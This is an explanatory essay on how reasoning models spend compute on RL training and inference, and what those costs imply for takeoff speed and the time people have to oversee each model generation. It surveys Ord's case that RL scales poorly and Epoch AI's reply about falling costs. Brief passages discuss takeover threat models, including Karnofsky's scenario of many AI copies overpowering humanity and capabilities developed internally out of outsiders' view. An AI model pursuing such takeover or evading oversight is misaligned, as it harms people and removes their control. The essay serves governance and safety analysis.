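# What the Compute Costs of Reasoning Models Imply for Takeoff Speed and Oversight Time

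## How reasoning models use compute, and what takeoff speed and oversight time mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained with rewards for correct results to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and its competitors soon followed. These models perform better when developers use more computation, or compute, to train them to reason, and when users let them work longer on each question. Both take a great deal of compute.

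The cost of these improvements, and how long it stays high, may affect how suddenly AI abilities grow and how much time people have to check one generation of models before the next arrives. Researchers disagree about these effects, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which costs a developer pays once and which recur every time somebody uses the model.

### One model, from pre-training to use

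The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published unusually full accounts of its training costs, so its reasoning model R1, from January 2025, is a good example. R1 is old now and was cheap to train even then, but reasoning models are still usually trained in the same stages.

DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The first stage of V3's training was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A token is a word or piece of a word. Models read and write in tokens, and companies bill for use by the token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. This took 2.66 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Researchers often measure training runs in FLOP, or individual arithmetic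 operations. V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on each token, so a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This compute gives the model a general grasp of language, facts and code, and the ability to make plausible attempts at problems it cannot yet solve reliably. The developer pays for pre-training once, no matter how many questions people later ask V3.

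RL training comes next. RL stands for reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, and a checker rewards it when the result is correct. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first version, R1-Zero, the pre-trained model received problems in mathematics, coding and logic and wrote 16 separate attempts at each, at first of up to 32,768 tokens apiece. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. Nobody graded the working. The training algorithm then scored every attempt against its own group:

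score = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Useful problems are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time, and their answers must be easy to check. The research group Epoch AI gives this as the reason RL has worked best in areas such as mathematics and programming.

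Much of the compute in this stage goes into writing the attempts. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million of them over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts grew steadily longer, although the training did not directly reward length. The run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and a later run, which produced the more readable R1, took roughly 80 hours. Including some data preparation, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, puts this total at only about 5% of the compute for the whole model.

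The developer runs RL training once, like pre-training. As a side effect, the model writes much longer answers, so every question takes more compute.

RL's share of training compute has grown since R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pre-training cost on the later stages of training a successor. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further for its coding model Composer 1.5 than for the previous version, using the same pre-trained base, and the later training used more compute than the base had, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*. It is unclear how large RL's share should become. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for RL under a fixed total budget rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are at most a thousandth of V3's size, so the upward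 trend is probably more informative than the percentages.

These figures all exclude the cost of finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs for released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A rival that already knows which ideas work can avoid some of this spending.

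The last stage is use. Inference compute is the computation that a trained model takes up when somebody uses it, and somebody pays for it every time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts all the stages into one rough formula, which leaves out constant factors:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens it writes each time. If answers grow from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, the first two terms don't change and the last grows tenfold. With V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, total compute for use exceeds pre-training compute after about 15 billion 1,000-token answers, or 1.5 billion 10,000-token answers. Epoch AI guesses that developers will keep spending roughly comparable amounts on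 internal development and on serving users, though it calls this speculative.

An inference budget is the most compute, tokens or money that a model may use on one task. The formula also shows that a developer can raise this budget by a factor of thousands for a single important question without much effect on its yearly total, though it could not do so for every customer.

A model can use extra inference compute to work longer or to attempt the same question many times. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's RL training, solved 12%. Asking such a model to think longer helps little; Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4 ran into sharply diminishing returns. The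 value of extra inference compute therefore depends partly on RL training. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord found that RL gave one model a notable boost at a fixed length of working, and a much larger boost by enabling it to work productively for about 30 times longer. Models also differ in compute extrapolation, the ability to keep improving with more inference compute per task than they used in training.

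### Why the charts use a logarithm

OpenAI published two charts with o1, one for RL training and one for thinking time. Both show accuracy rising smoothly with compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. Researchers use this scale because each such multiplication tends to bring a similar gain. On an ordinary scale, most of the points would bunch up at the left and the curve would seem to flatten.

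Here is an invented example, in which every order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in spending adds ten points to a test score.

| Spending per task | Score | Extra cost of the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | |
| $10 | 60% | $9 |
| $100 | 70% | $90 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $900 |

The points on the chart form a straight line, but each ten-point gain costs ten times as much as the one before. Whether progress slows depends on how spending grows. If spending rises tenfold every year, the score rises ten points a year. If it starts at $10 and rises by only $10 a year, the score gains three points in the first year, fewer than two in the second and about one in the third. Lower prices shift the whole line, so if compute becomes ten times cheaper, $100 buys the 80% score that used to cost $1,000.

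The line on a chart of this kind must eventually flatten, because a percentage can't exceed 100. Equal gains in test score can also differ in practical value, since a small gain may make a system reliable enough to do a job unattended.

### What takeoff speed can mean

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI. Writers have measured it in several ways. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as the time from AGI (AI at about human level across the board) to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post *Not all short timelines are created equal* calls both of those terms slippery and prefers to measure change in the outside world, by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the earlier human pace, each calendar year would bring after AI took over scientists' intellectual work. Other writing,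 including *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, measures takeoff by the growth of the world economy.

Tom Davidson's definition of takeoff speed, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most useful one for questions about cost. It measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Could readily" means that AI is able to do the tasks and that there are enough chips to run all the copies needed, so a system that can do a job but costs too much to run at scale does not yet count.

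People who argue about a fast or slow takeoff may mean any of three things. One is the size of a single jump, meaning how much more a system can do after one change. In a small example, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's attempts to 65,536 tokens late in training, and both the model's accuracy and the length of its attempts jumped at that step.

Takeoff speed can also mean the rate of improvement over a year, which can be very high without any large jump. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumed continuous progress and still gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five years. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also treats a sudden jump around human-level AI and the speed of growth afterwards as separate questions.

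The remaining sense of takeoff speed is how quickly a new ability spreads to many users, and it is the one that the cost of each use affects most directly. Chips that could run a million copies of a model can run only ten thousand if each copy needs 100 times the inference compute. A developer might therefore make a large jump in ability that hardly anyone can afford to use. Prices might also fall for a year while the most capable models don't improve, and existing abilities would then spread quickly.

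### The oversight window

The oversight window is the time people have to test, correct or withhold a model before a more capable successor exists. It starts when the model's abilities first exist inside the developer, before the public hears of it. If a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, releases it on 1 May and finishes a stronger one on 1 July, the window is four months long, and only the developer and any testers it invites can examine the model during the first two months.

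Training time limits how soon a successor can arrive. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) put training time at about three months for a new leading model and much less for improvements made after pre-training, such as R1-Zero's 198 hours of RL. A developer that improves its models through further RL on an existing base can, in principle, produce successors faster than one that pre-trains each time, at least until the RL runs become very large.

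Testing takes up part of the oversight window, and reasoning models take more compute to test. DeepSeek ran each AIME question 64 times to get a stable score for R1, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per run, which allows up to 2.1 million tokens per question. A test that uses less compute can miss a capability, because a model may fail a task with little inference compute and succeed with more.

A developer's staff may also use a model for weeks or months before release. In that time, the model can do useful work, including on its successor, while outsiders know little about it. Ord warned in the Forethought essay that companies could scale up their best models considerably this way without anyone outside knowing. The period of internal use ends when the next model is ready, so it can last no longer than the interval between models.

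How soon the ability becomes cheap matters because correcting or withholding a model gets harder as more people can run something equivalent. Frontier cost is what the newest capability costs to use when it first appears, and fixed-capability cost is what it costs to reach one unchanging level of performance. Frontier cost can rise from model to model while fixed-capability cost falls. Distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger or more expensive system, is one way to lower fixed-capability cost. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples from R1's training pipeline. It released them together with R1 for anyone to download, after which nobody could withhold those abilities.

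Compute costs therefore affect both takeoff speed and the time available for oversight. Expensive training can delay the next model, and expensive use limits how many copies can run when an ability first appears, which gives people some time to study it while it is still rare. Falling prices or better methods weaken both effects. There are three main views on how much compute costs will slow takeoff. Ord thinks RL scales so poorly that its costs will slow takeoff. Others expect the price of any given ability to fall so fast that the slowdown will be brief. A third view is that AI systems that do AI research will find improvements faster than compute costs can hold them back.

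## The case that poorly scaling reinforcement learning slows takeoff

Toby Ord argues that a tenfold increase in RL training improves a model much less than a tenfold increase in inference compute does. He thinks RL looked cost-effective only because developers had spent so little on it, and that this advantage had nearly run out by late 2025. Further gains from compute would then have to come mainly from letting models reason for longer, which raises the cost of every use. Training runs would produce smaller jumps in capability, and the first systems able to do a person's job might cost too much to run in large numbers.

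His evidence covers models from o1 in 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so the figures are now dated. The argument could still apply to newer models, but only if the slopes for these older ones were typical.

### Two slopes on one pair of charts

The two charts that OpenAI published with o1 plot its accuracy on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, against RL compute and inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each axis covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude, and a later version with relative numbers confirms this. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 version of his essay, read off the slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL took it only from about 33% to about 66%. For each tenfold increase, that gives:

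inference: (80 − 20) ÷ 2 = 30 points

RL: (66 − 33) ÷ 2 = 16.5 points

Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. The scale is logarithmic, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL as of inference. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference or 10,000 times more RL. Multiplying RL by some factor does only as much as multiplying inference by the square root of that factor, so ten times the RL does about as much as three times the tokens.

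The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the calculation gives 3.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 4,000 times more RL. The difference between the two figures isn't reliable, because the underlying values were read by eye from a few dots.

Other results support the inference slope. Scores for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, rose at almost the same rate on another version of AIME, as did scores for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, scores leveled off below 80% or rose more slowly.

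Ord's main check on the RL slope is a chart from OpenAI's April 2025 launch video for o3, the successor to o1. It covers three orders of magnitude of o1's training and one more of o3's, and the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the first reading. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, reasoned that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. A model with that little total training would probably have done very badly on AIME.

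Ord also compared whole models. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute for o3. Ord's rule then implies that o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match o3, and OpenAI's chart of the two models shows roughly that gap. Ord found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench (real software problems) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions). The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because he had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and inferred a tenfold increase from the rule he was checking.

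The comparisons between models also count the effects of OpenAI's other improvements as gains from RL. If better data or algorithms produced some of those gains, the extra RL compute contributed less than Ord's rule implies.

This evidence makes it likely that RL scaled worse than inference in OpenAI's early reasoning models, but it is weak support for a general law. The training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test, and they don't show absolute amounts of compute. Ord infers that other companies' RL scales no better because their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but companies could reach similar results with quite different amounts of RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slope may depend on the training method.

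### Why RL does not replace longer working

RL is meant to let a model solve problems that it could not have solved before, however long it reasoned, and one might object that the two slopes miss this. Ord largely agrees that RL does this, but he argues that it does so mostly by teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which the user then has to pay for.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the direct effect of RL on Sonnet 3.7 from the effect of letting the model work longer. He compared it with what he took to be its base, an October 2024 release commonly called Sonnet 3.6. He first estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote only as many tokens as the base model, and counted the improvement over the base model as the direct effect of RL. He attributed the rest of the gain to the extra tokens.

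| Test | Direct gain from RL, in points | Gain from longer working, in points | Share from longer working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning cost up to 30 times as much per question. An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI suggested an even split between the two effects. But they measured RL's direct effect using Sonnet 3.7 with thinking mode turned off, when the model still wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's. Ord's method corrects for this extra length.

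Sonnet 3.6 may not have been the actual base model for Sonnet 3.7, and if the actual base was better, RL's direct effect was even smaller. The larger gap in the evidence is that Sonnet 3.7 was a first-generation reasoning model, and Ord could not get data showing how the split changes when a developer uses ten times more RL.

### From a test score to a GPT-level step

Points on a mathematics test are hard to relate to AI progress in general, so Ord converted them into a more familiar unit. The steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates, one by Andy Jones from work on board games and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, suggest that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match 100 times more training. Doubling the orders of magnitude again for RL gives:

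100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL

Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is sensitive to the first conversion. In his earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he wrote that ten times more inference often has the same effect as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pre-training. Across that range, a GPT-level step takes 100 to 10,000 times more inference, which corresponds to 10,000 to 100 million times more RL. The million is near the middle. Even 10,000 times more RL would be a large increase for a developer that already spends heavily on it, though no longer an absurd one for a single GPT-level step.

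### When RL stopped being nearly free

Poor scaling did not matter much at first. Total training compute is pre-training plus RL, and when RL is a tiny part of the total, multiplying it by ten hardly changes the bill. If pre-training counts as 1, successive tenfold increases in RL look like this:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 |
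| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 |

Under Ord's rule, every row gives about the same improvement, roughly what a user would get from three times as many tokens. He uses the first row to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. A company with many users would much rather pay 9% more for training once than triple the cost of every answer. In the third row, which starts with equal compute for RL and pre-training, the same improvement requires 5.5 times as much training compute.

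Developers did start by spending little on RL. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, RL took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 20% for R1. The two estimates differ by a factor of about five, even though DeepSeek was the most open of the leading developers.

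Reinforcement learning produced large gains early on. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 reached a rating of 1,673 on the programming contest site Codeforces, better than 89% of competitors. An early version of o3, trained with more RL, reached 2,724, or the 99.8th percentile. It did so without the elaborate hand-built system for choosing among attempts that OpenAI had made for a specialised version of o1. RL at this stage used little compute and was plainly worth it, which Ord doesn't dispute.

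Work at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signaled that this stage was ending. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, and a chart in the launch video showed RL and pre-training compute as about equal. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

It is less clear how much xAI's spending improved Grok 4. Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the model's performance did not seem to have improved significantly, and called this inconclusive support for his view. xAI reported smooth gains throughout the run and a score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzle test, nearly double the score of a leading competitor. It had also made its training six times more compute-efficient and collected data in many new domains. One model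 with that many changes can't settle how RL scales, but it shows that a developer could reach parity by mid-2025.

In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another million-fold increase in RL would multiply the total by about half a million, which he rounds up to a million. For xAI, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity to train one model.

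The October version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, still allowed for one more jump in reasoning from ten times more RL. In November he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more, because he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity.

Josh You of Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion about timing in May 2025, without relying on Ord's slopes. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. He forecast that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months once it made up a large part of all training compute. From then on, it could grow no faster than the total, which was growing only about fourfold a year.

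RL compute that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold a year. If total compute grows fourfold a year, the gap between them shrinks about 250-fold a year, so RL would catch up in ten months if it started 100 times behind and in fifteen months if it started 1,000 times behind. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

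Ord's rule and You's forecast together imply that gains from RL compute will slow sharply. At the earlier pace, a year's growth in RL compute improved performance as much as using about 30 times as many tokens. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, a year's growth is equivalent to using only twice as many tokens, and a million-fold increase in RL compute takes ten years.

You was less pessimistic about capabilities than this combination suggests. He thought the published RL curves looked fairly similar to those for pre-training, and that progress might stay fast if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far. He also pointed to limits unrelated to chips, such as a shortage of suitably hard problems with checkable answers. His forecast that growth in RL compute had to slow is the stronger part of the case, because it requires only that RL compute can't keep growing faster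 than the total training compute it is part of. The forecast doesn't establish how much that slowdown would matter.

### Two possible causes

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord proposed a reason why RL might scale poorly, based on how much information a model can learn from each token it processes.

In pre-training, the model predicts each token and then sees the correct one, so it can learn from every token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Once the model has learned how language works, it can predict much of that information, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are new to it for most of pre-training.

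In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed. If it passes with probability p, the result carries this much information:

bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. It provides 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 99%, where the result is rarely a surprise. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, compared with 3 bits per token in pre-training. For tasks that take people an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt might use a million tokens, which would lower the maximum per token another hundredfold.

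These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord qualifies them. A model may not absorb all the information in its pre-training data, and much of that information is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. By contrast, it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt at a valuable task succeeded. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit of information.

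This explanation of the charts has another problem. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative than pre-training, its line on a logarithmic chart would move right by four orders of magnitude but stay just as steep. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Longer attempts could make reinforcement learning scale worse with compute. During R1-Zero's training, the length of its attempts grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute raises it half as much as it would if attempts stayed the same length.

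Ord found the same factor of two between RL and inference, though the match may be partly luck. His million-fold estimate implies that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, so if attempts lengthen in this pattern, that would explain only part of the difference. A developer might get a steeper slope by keeping attempts short or training the model to reason more concisely, though the problem is harder to avoid on tasks that need many steps.

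### What this would mean for takeoff

On this view, a large jump from training alone becomes less likely. In the pre-training era, a developer could make one run 100 times larger than the last and get a model that was better at nearly everything. If RL needs something like a million times more compute for the same effect, no single run can provide it. A new method could still produce a jump. Ord accepts that new kinds of compute scaling may keep arriving as old ones run out, but says nobody can count on it.

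Jumps in capability may also be narrower with RL than with pre-training. Pre-training covers every subject people write about, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found abilities that the developers had not known about. RL improves the abilities that developers choose to train. Ord's example is a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but could not have played noughts and crosses against a child. He hypothesizes that there will be fewer surprises outside the trained areas as developers rely more on RL. Inside those areas, RL can take a system past human level without slowing down, so the narrowness is less reassuring if AI research is one of them.

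The other part of the argument concerns running costs. Under the older pattern, a developer that finished training a human-level system would already own enough chips to run millions of copies, by Amodei's estimate. The copies would probably cost much less than human workers, so the developer could put them to work at once and spend the profits on chips to run more. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that heavy use of inference compute weakens this loop at the start, because the same chips can then run far fewer copies.

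In an invented example, a person does a job for $100 an hour, and a system that got all its ability from pre-training could do it for $2. A system that needed 100 times as much inference compute to do the same job would cost $200 an hour. It would be at human level, but hardly any employer would use it. Ord suggests that researchers might then have time to study such systems, and policymakers to see them demonstrated, before the systems transformed society.

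In 2025, some AI models already cost as much per hour of human-equivalent work as a human engineer, or more. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* draws on a chart from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. The chart plots cost against time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. At its time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost about $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do, so a new ability was most expensive when it first appeared.

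Ord warns against relying on the comparison with wages. METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and the true costs may have been several times lower. If o3's true cost were a third of the estimate, it would be just below the price of human labor.

In a well-known scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky, whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, and the copies together overpower humanity. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, uses the reasoning above to argue that this is much less plausible if the first such systems cost as much to run as o3 did at its highest setting, about $3,000 for a single ARC-AGI task.

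High running costs limit how many copies of a model can run, but they don't prevent a few expensive uses. Ord notes that someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need good answers to only a few questions, and could afford a lot of inference compute for each.

Developers can also use inference compute to train their next models. In a reply to the forum post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the main purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. The developer would run the model at length internally, then train the successor to reach the same answers with less compute. Outsiders might never see the expensive versions. In his first essay on the subject, Ord similarly warned that repeating this process could lead to explosive growth in capabilities. His case for a slower takeoff is therefore strongest if most of the extra inference compute goes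 to customers.

Ord's later forecast, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), was fairly modest. He wrote that compute scaling had driven much of AI progress since 2020 and would become perhaps half as important. In February 2026 he thought RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a much larger training run. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, so rapid progress in 2026 would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

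## The case that falling costs make the slowdown brief

Several of Ord's critics accept that a new ability may be expensive at first, but they doubt it will stay that way. If the price of a given task falls five- or tenfold a year, a system that costs too much to replace anyone now could be affordable within a year or two. High running costs would then give researchers and governments only a short time to prepare.

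Ord's cost comparisons used models that were the best available when they came out, so they show the cost of frontier capability. His critics are more interested in what a fixed level of capability costs.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged for them. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

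The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper in a year, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though the old score can now be matched for a tenth of its original cost.

METR (2026) pointed out in a July note on ways to measure ability that fixed-capability cost exists only for scores a model can reach. New models often reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. A fall in this cost therefore affects how soon an existing ability spreads, but it is a poor guide to when the next one will arrive.

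### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed with much of Ord's argument. It accepted that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL compute on tasks a model can already solve, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely through longer, costlier outputs.

Epoch AI disagreed about how long the extra cost lasts. It estimated, "very roughly", that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also thought the evidence for Ord's 10,000-fold RL estimate was too thin.

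It gives the example of an AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate of fivefold a year, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000.

Epoch AI's real example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at its low setting with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, though this estimate comes from one pair of models on one test.

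Larger datasets give a similar figure, with wide confidence intervals. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models with the best score at their price, costs fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics test, costs fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 26). For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, they had only 13 data points, and the interval of 0.7 to 32 is consistent with no fall. This gap in the evidence is serious because software work is closer than exam questions to the jobs that matter for takeoff.

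In an earlier series, Epoch AI found much larger declines, with prices per token falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and score. Those prices don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and Epoch AI later called the series less than ideal evidence for this dispute.

How fast costs fall also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. If that pattern holds, abilities near the frontier get cheaper fastest, which would strengthen the case for a brief slowdown. But higher spending on inference also explained part of the progress. At a fixed cost, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast, though the effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests.

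### Why the same score gets cheaper

Several changes together reduce the price. Developers learn to get the same ability from a smaller model through better data and training methods. The compute needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses on it, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the compute. Developers can also build a large model that uses only a small share of its parameters on each token. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anybody can download and run) from June 2026. It has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, and it matched or beat leading closed models on long coding tasks at about a sixth of the serving price.

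Distillation moves the cost of long reasoning from use to training. The developer pays once for the strong model's reasoning, and the smaller model trained on it can then often reach similar answers cheaply.

Developers can also train models to reason in fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The FrontierMath example shows that using fewer tokens can save money even when the price per token rises.

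Companies have also found ways to serve the same model faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts, which is faster than having the large model write one token at a time. Other methods save memory. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token as it writes, and these can fill a chip's memory when the text is long. Compressing them, or moving some to cheaper memory, lets one chip serve more people at once. With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens at each step.

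Finally, chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Almost all of the gain came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much chips, algorithms and competition each contributed. Many companies can serve an open-weight model, so they have little room to charge more than it costs to run. The researchers therefore treated the faster decline among all models, compared with open-weight ones, as the effect of shrinking profit margins. They divided the open-weight decline by the improvement in chips and attributed the rest to algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. Their figures imply these yearly factors, which multiply to give the total:

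| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| More competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The total differs mainly because of competition, which can't keep cutting prices once margins are thin. The algorithmic part is steadier, though it isn't well established either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2 figure but warns that it comes from two tests and a few open models over a short period. An older estimate in the same paper gives some support. It puts the fall in pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance at a factor of about 2.7 a year from 2012 to 2023, or a halving every 8.4 months.

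Epoch AI also has doubts about its own range. Below some size, a model may be unable to work well as a general agent, however well its developer distills it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do unusually well on benchmarks. Part of the measured fall in cost may therefore reflect cheap models that match an expensive one on benchmarks but not in ordinary use.

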